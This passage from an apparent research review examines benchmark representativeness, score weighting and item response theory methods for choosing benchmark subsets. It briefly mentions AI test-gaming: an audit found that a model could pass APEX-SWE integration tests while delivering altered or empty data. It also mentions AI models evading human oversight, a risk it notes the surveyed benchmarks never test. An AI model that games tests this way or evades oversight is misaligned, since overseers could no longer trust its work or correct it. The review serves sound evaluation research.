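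Among the 43 agent benchmarks in the study, GDPval's public tasks cover the most skills (58.5%) and tie with GAIA for the most domains (47.8%). GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants, was not built from a list of occupations. Coverage alone therefore can't show whether a benchmark was built from such a list or just happens to be varied.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), by other researchers, extends GDPval with 83 new tasks from 36 additional occupations. The new tasks take an expert a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval. The paper describes the new set as "not a GDP-weighted sample", and the set has too few tasks per occupation to support separate results for each.

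Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, selected items by the demands they place on a model instead of by occupation. They defined 18 cognitive capabilities, such as planning and working memory, each with a scale from 0 (not required) to 5 (a level that few people have). GPT-4o rated 200 randomly drawn items from each candidate dataset on these scales. The team then set a target for how common each level of demand should be:

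target share = 0.7 × observed share + 0.3 × flat share

Suppose 2% of the rated items demand level 4 in planning. A flat distribution would put 16.7% of the items at each of the six levels, so the target is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 16.7% = 6.4%. The observed part keeps common demands common, and the flat part adds enough difficult items to show where a model starts to fail. The team chose how many items to take from each dataset to match the target as closely as possible, with no dataset supplying more than 10%. They aimed for about 20,000 items and got 19,535. One dataset now makes up about 11% because the team had to drop other datasets whose answers software couldn't score.

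This is more careful than merging whole datasets, but the observed shares come from existing benchmarks, not from work. If benchmark makers have neglected a kind of demand, the target understates it too. The flat part can't fix this, because it can only increase the share of items that already exist. After the team merged similar capabilities into eight dimensions, no item reached level 5 on any of them. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the battery has too little long-range planning, tool use and work with images. Rating real workplace tasks on the same scales would have been more direct, but most jobs have no suitable dataset, so they surveyed 410 employees about which capabilities matter in their work and used the answers to weight the models' results.

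### What coverage misses

A benchmark can contain the right tasks and still score only part of the work. Hua and colleagues audited all 25 public Integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from Mercor. These tasks require a model to connect cloud and business services. The researchers read the test code to see whether it compares the data a model delivers with the source data. The tests check all of the relevant content in 12 tasks, some of it in 10 and none in three. In 13 of the 25 tasks, a model could therefore deliver altered data and still pass every test.

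One task is to upload a file of user records to a storage service. The researchers wrote three faulty programs: one uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled all the email addresses. All three passed the task's six tests but failed once the researchers added one check against the original file. Another task is to archive support tickets. A program that never accessed the ticket system and uploaded an empty table passed all 14 tests.

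The researchers confirmed the problem for only these two tasks by running programs, and judged the other 11 from the code. Two of the researchers independently classified all 25 tasks and agreed on 21. The audit doesn't measure how often models deliver wrong data, and it covers one type of task in one benchmark. But it reveals a weakness in coverage studies, which classify items by the work requested. The upload task counts as record-keeping even though its tests never check whether the records are correct.

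### Coverage of safety risks

Researchers can also measure coverage against a list of risks instead of jobs. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act names capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that developers of the most powerful models should evaluate. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, sorted these into 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with every category that applied. To check the labels, experts classified a stratified random sample of 597 questions. The model's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

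On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Only 31 questions in the collection concerned offensive hacking, and five concerned autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Two propensities, both about how AI systems interact with each other, also had no questions. The six benchmarks would still have 77% coverage under the definition used for work, because 17 of the 22 categories have at least one question.

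The zeros show that these six benchmarks provide no evidence about several serious risks, but they don't show that nobody tests for them. Most of the six are general benchmarks, such as MMLU and a test of common sense. Prandi and colleagues did not include purpose-built tests of dangerous capabilities, although their survey lists SecureBio, a biosecurity test, among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

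Some of the labels are also doubtful. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, as tests of the tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The validation sample included only 30 questions from this benchmark. Gemini also labeled 6,649 MMLU questions as tests of processing images, sound or other media, although the authors acknowledge that most of these only describe such media in text.

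The totals depend heavily on MMLU, which supplies 115,700 of the questions. The MMLU test itself has only about 14,000, so most of the rest must be training questions distributed with it. Prandi and colleagues therefore also report averages that count each benchmark equally. The doubtful harmful-use category makes up 0.95% of all questions, but 12.35% under equal weighting.

### Choosing the weights

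Any average over several kinds of task requires weights, and O\*NET doesn't determine which ones to use. The model in the earlier office example succeeds at 90% of programming tasks and 50% of other work. Suppose that programming makes up 10% of employment, 20% of wages and 40% of what people currently use AI for. The same results then give three different scores:

| Weights | Programming's share | Model's score |
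|---|---|---|
| Employment | 10% | 54% |
| Wages | 20% | 58% |
| Current AI use | 40% | 66% |

Weighting tasks by employment is the natural choice for estimating how many workers AI could affect. Wages are closer to economic value, but they give little weight to low-paid work such as personal care. Weighting by current use shows a developer how well a model serves its existing users, but it underrepresents work that models can't yet do, because people tend to use AI for what it already does well. Prunty and colleagues criticise usage-based estimates as backward-looking for this reason.

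Weights based on time spent can also differ from weights based on importance. In the survey by Prunty and colleagues, checking ranked among the most important activities but took 10.2 hours a week, whereas computer use took 15.7 hours and ranked lower. A company that wants to save time would weight these activities differently from one that wants to avoid costly mistakes.

Hudson chose benchmark weights for ranking models, so a benchmark counts for more if the best models still get different scores on it, if many models have results on it, and if those models are recent. The weights suit a bank choosing between leading models, but the resulting ratings can't show how much of the bank's work a model could do, because a benchmark for a common task gets almost no weight if every leading model does that task equally well.

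For safety, potential harm matters more than how often a situation occurs. Attempts to evade human oversight might be a tiny fraction of a model's behaviour and still be the main reason not to release it. No equivalent of labour statistics exists for weighting risks by severity, so a single combined score would mostly reflect its makers' opinions. Reporting results separately for each risk avoids this.

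Publishing separate results for each category of work also lets employers and labour ministries apply their own weights, but each category needs enough items. If GDPval's tasks were random draws, the 30 tasks per occupation in the full set would give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for one occupation at a success rate of 50%. For a sector with five equally weighted occupations and 150 tasks, the margin would be about eight points.

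## Experiments that choose items with item response theory

A benchmark with enough items for every category of work is expensive to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that testing one model on HELM takes more than 4,000 hours of processor time, or over $10,000 in fees. Researchers have therefore looked for small subsets of existing benchmarks that give nearly the same score as the full set. Many use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test takers' ability and items' difficulty from right and wrong answers. Testing organisations use IRT for exams such as the SAT.

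### Ability, difficulty and information

In the two-parameter model, the chance that a language model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the language model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. Abilities have no natural unit, so researchers usually set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

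The information an item gives about ability is a²P(1 − P). For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model at θ = 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, so the information is 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. A model at θ = 3 has a 98.9% chance, so the information is 0.02. Nearly all models that strong get the item right, so it does little to distinguish between them.

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items like this one would give a standard error of 0.13 for the average model and 0.64 for the strong model. Adding information this way assumes that answers to different items are related only through ability. *Enough is enough*, a forum post about diminishing returns from extra items, points out that real benchmark data violate this assumption. If ten questions refer to the same passage, a model that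 misreads the passage may miss all ten.

### Fixed and adaptive subsets

Maia Polo and colleagues used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks with about 29,000 items. They fitted a two-parameter item response model with several abilities to the answers of three-quarters of the models. They then clustered each benchmark's items into 100 groups with similar parameters and kept the item closest to the centre of each group.

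A new model answers only these 100 items. Each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group, so an item whose group contains 3% of the benchmark has a weight of 3%. The final estimate combines this weighted score with IRT predictions for the items the model did not answer.

For MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the estimates for newly released models were off by 1.9 percentage points on average. A simple random sample of 100 questions would be off by about four points on average for a model that scores 50%, and halving that error would take 400 questions. The models in the study are out of date, but later researchers still use the method as a baseline. Maia Polo and colleagues warned that the method could fail if capabilities rose rapidly or if a new model missed simple questions while answering complicated ones correctly. They recommended updating the items and parameters regularly.

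Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, instead chose different items for each model, as some computer-based exams do for students. After every answer, their software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that is most informative at that level. A strong model and a weak one may both get about half of their items right, so the score is the estimated ability, not the percentage correct.

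The researchers fitted the item parameters to 102 models from the leaderboard. They then tested six other models at between 61 and 94 points during their training. One measure was how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same ability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge. Another was how much the scores fluctuated from one point in training to the next. Lower values are better on both:

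| Measure | Items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in predicted ranks comes from scoring by ability. Adaptive selection accounts for most of the improvement in stability, but it hardly improves the ranks with 500 items.

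The experiment covers models during their initial training, so it doesn't show how well the method compares finished, leading models. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that items none of the 102 models answered correctly all get practically the same maximum difficulty. A much better model would soon reach those items, and the test could no longer measure how much better it was. Hofmann and colleagues also recommend refitting the parameters regularly.

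### When random subsets do as well

Later comparisons of IRT selection with random subsets give mixed results. IRT selection is most likely to outperform random selection when the new model resembles those used for fitting, when there are many varied models to fit on, and when the subset is a tiny part of the benchmark.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, examined how much resemblance matters. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark and 50 items for each new model. In one test, the new models were a random quarter of all the models. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half and had to estimate the scores of the top 30%. The average errors, in percentage points, included these:

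| Method | Similar new models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression method learns from the old models how answers to the 50 items relate to the full score. For similar models it beat the tinyBenchmarks method even though its items were random, so good prediction seems to matter more than careful selection. For stronger models it had to extrapolate and did far worse than a plain average. The tinyBenchmarks method also lost its advantage with these models. The original test of that method on newly released models was easier, because a model released a few weeks later isn't necessarily stronger than all its predecessors.

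The corrected average was the only method that still beat the plain average for stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on each item from the old models' answers and uses the predictions to adjust for an easy or hard sample:

estimate = sample score + (average prediction for all items − average prediction for sampled items)

Suppose a model scores 60% on the sample, and the predictions average 65% for the sampled items and 62% for the whole benchmark. The sample is probably three points easier than the benchmark, so the corrected estimate is 57%. Poor predictions make the correction less useful, but they don't bias the estimate, because the items are chosen at random.

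Zhang and colleagues also write that random sampling beats every other method if it uses twice as many items, but their own averages don't fully support this. For similar models, regression on 50 random items had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, dispute that selection matters little. With 30 models for fitting, they got smaller errors by choosing items that predict the full score without duplicating one another. With very few models, their selection method performed poorly too.

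*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) had only 12 models for 29,309 items, which was a serious constraint. The study selected the most informative items and checked whether they ranked the models in the same order as the full set. When models were ranked by percentage correct, 400 items chosen this way put about 78% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 93% for random items. A second criterion, which allows for uncertainty about each item's difficulty, also reached 93%. Neither criterion reliably beat random choice at any subset size.

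Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the reference ranking, which comes from the same fitted model and which almost any subset can easily recover. That explains why random items did well, but not why the simpler criterion did so much worse. The simpler criterion more likely did worse because it measures information at a single ability level, and items that are informative there may not separate models at other levels. The reference ranking was also uncertain, since the analysis could confidently separate only two of the 66 pairs of models.

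*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent, using many test runs with little variety among them. The agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours to run. She and Lin fitted their methods to 287 runs and tested them on the next 287. With 200 or more questions, clustering gave larger errors than random sampling. Dividing the questions into 200 bands of difficulty and taking one from each gave an average error of 1.40 points, compared with 1.79 for random sampling. Adaptive selection that modelled several abilities had the lowest average error, 1.03 points, but the team chose difficulty bands for everyday use because they were simpler to operate.

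She and Lin suggest that successive versions of one agent produce too few distinct patterns of answers to estimate several parameters per item. Clever selection also has less error to remove when the subset is a larger fraction of the benchmark, because drawing n of N items at random multiplies the usual random error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)). This factor is 0.78 for 200 of 519 questions but almost 1 for 100 of 14,000.

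*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, with 70 benchmarks and subsets of 2% to 50% of each benchmark. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.47 points for random sampling, 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks and 2.92 for BestRand, the paper's own method. BestRand draws 128 random subsets from a larger random pool and runs five models on the pool. It then keeps the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.

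Matching the scores this way helps because models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If a random subset happens to be easy, nearly all the scores are too high, and averaging over more models doesn't remove the error. BestRand also had the smallest error when the new models were more recent than those used for selection, at 1.73 points compared with 2.01 for random sampling and 2.27 for tinyBenchmarks. But the main experiments gave every method only five models to learn from, which is far too few to estimate discrimination and difficulty for thousands of items. With hundreds of models, the methods that learn from past answers improved, and the best of them were about as accurate as BestRand.

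### Fidelity to a benchmark is not representativeness

Most of these experiments judge a subset by how closely it reproduces the full benchmark's score or ranking. A close match doesn't show that the benchmark represents its target population. In the earlier office example, 80% of the items were programming problems, and the model scored 82% although it could do only 54% of office work. A perfect 100-item subset would use a fifth of the items and also give 82%, which is 28 points too high.

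tinyBenchmarks weights each group of items by its share of the benchmark, so a group that makes up 3% of the benchmark gets a weight of 3%, even if such tasks are 30% of real work. Random subsets have the same problem, because they are drawn from the benchmark and not from real work. NIST's generalized accuracy also has this problem.

tinyBenchmarks therefore supports only part of the claim for which Bean and colleagues cite it, that a small, well-designed dataset can cost less and have higher construct validity than a large one. It shows that a small dataset can be cheap and faithful. To test the claim about validity, researchers would need a criterion outside the benchmark. They could, for example, compare a small representative benchmark with a large convenience sample and see which better predicts success on a random sample of real tasks.

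Hofmann and colleagues come closest, because they test predictions against a second benchmark. But MMLU and ARC Challenge both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, so they may leave out the same kinds of tasks. The test also concerns only ranks. The blogger shash42 observes in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that 90% accuracy on a benchmark rarely means a model can do 90% of the tasks the benchmark is named after.

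Selecting items for discrimination can make a benchmark less representative. A single-ability IRT model fitted to the office benchmark will mostly measure programming ability. Items on other work may depend on different skills and get low discrimination values. An item with a = 0.5 gives at most 0.06 units of information, a ninth of the maximum for an item with a = 1.5, so an adaptive test might consist almost entirely of programming items. Selection also drops items that every model gets right, although they are part of the work and should count in any estimate of how much of it a model can do.

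Designers of exams for people usually set content quotas in a test blueprint and let software choose the most informative items within each part. For a 100-item office test, the quotas could be 10 programming items and 90 non-programming items. The original benchmark has only 100 non-programming items, so the software would have almost no choice, and the designer would need to write more.

The designer could also fit a separate ability to each part and combine the results using population weights. She and Lin got better results with several abilities than with one, while Hofmann and colleagues got worse results and chose a single ability for each benchmark.

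### How IRT can help a designer

IRT can help identify faulty items. If a question has low discrimination, meaning that strong models do no better on it than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. Hofmann and colleagues checked their MMLU selections against a list of questions that reviewers had marked as mislabelled. A random set of 100 contained 0.75 of these on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. But low discrimination is only a reason to inspect an item, because a sound question about a neglected subject can also discriminate poorly.

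When every model misses a question, the scores alone can't show whether the question is faulty or just very hard. The specific wrong answers are more useful, because if the models agree with one another and disagree with the answer key, the key may be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. One refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the key said to check the pulse. No clinician reviewed the 107 questions, so the number of real errors among them is unknown.

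Information curves also show a designer where a benchmark lacks items of suitable difficulty. In the data of Mandujano Reyes, 88% of items gave almost no information about the strongest of the 12 models. That share fell to 6.5% after allowing for uncertainty about the items' difficulty, so a designer needs answers from enough models before concluding that harder items are missing. Writing harder items helps the test separate strong models, but makes it more representative only if the target population contains such tasks. Batteries matched to a target mix of demands have the same problem.

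Item response theory can put different versions of a test on one scale. Suppose a new edition of a benchmark keeps 50 questions from the old one, and their average difficulty is 0.2 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. If the two scales have the same spread, adding 0.5 to every difficulty and ability on the new scale converts them to the old one. This works only if the shared questions are still as hard for a model of the same ability. If they have leaked into training data, newer models will seem more able than they are.

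### Items chosen because a model failed

Some benchmark makers select items that current models get wrong. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the makers of Humanity's Last Exam tested every question on leading models before the exam's release in early 2025 and rejected those that a model answered correctly. The best initial score was about 8%. This filter partly caused the low scores, so they don't measure how often models fail on expert questions in general.

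*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies similar selection to questions that are easy for people. The team built its 544 questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. For example, one question is how many of the mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, so the effective sample size for estimating performance on new kinds of question is closer to 136 than to 544.

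The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%. Part of this drop is expected from chance alone, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still closer to what users need from a tool they rely on every day.

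The scores show that leading models still fail on some questions that people find easy, and which models are more consistent on this set. They don't measure how often a model fails on everyday questions. That rate is probably lower than the failure rate on this set, because the team looked for questions that cause failures. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but this figure also depends on how many visual questions the team included. The finding that extra reasoning helped less with images than with text is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it comes from comparing results on the same questions.

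Choosing questions because models failed them can also affect rankings. If most of the original failures came from one company's models, the questions would target those models' weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual perception benchmark that removes questions models already answer well, doesn't name the models used for screening and acknowledges that the effect on rankings is unknown. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the launch included a contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks that leading models fail. The entries will help find weaknesses, but a lower score on them would not mean that models had become less reliable.

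A team could estimate the everyday failure rate if it kept the questions that earlier models passed. Suppose it draws 10,000 questions at random from a log of everyday requests, and earlier models fail on 200 of them. If a new model fails on 10% of those 200 and on 0.1% of the other 9,800, its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. A benchmark made only of the 200 difficult questions would give 10%. Measuring the 0.1% would require thousands of questions that earlier models passed, which selection on failure discards.
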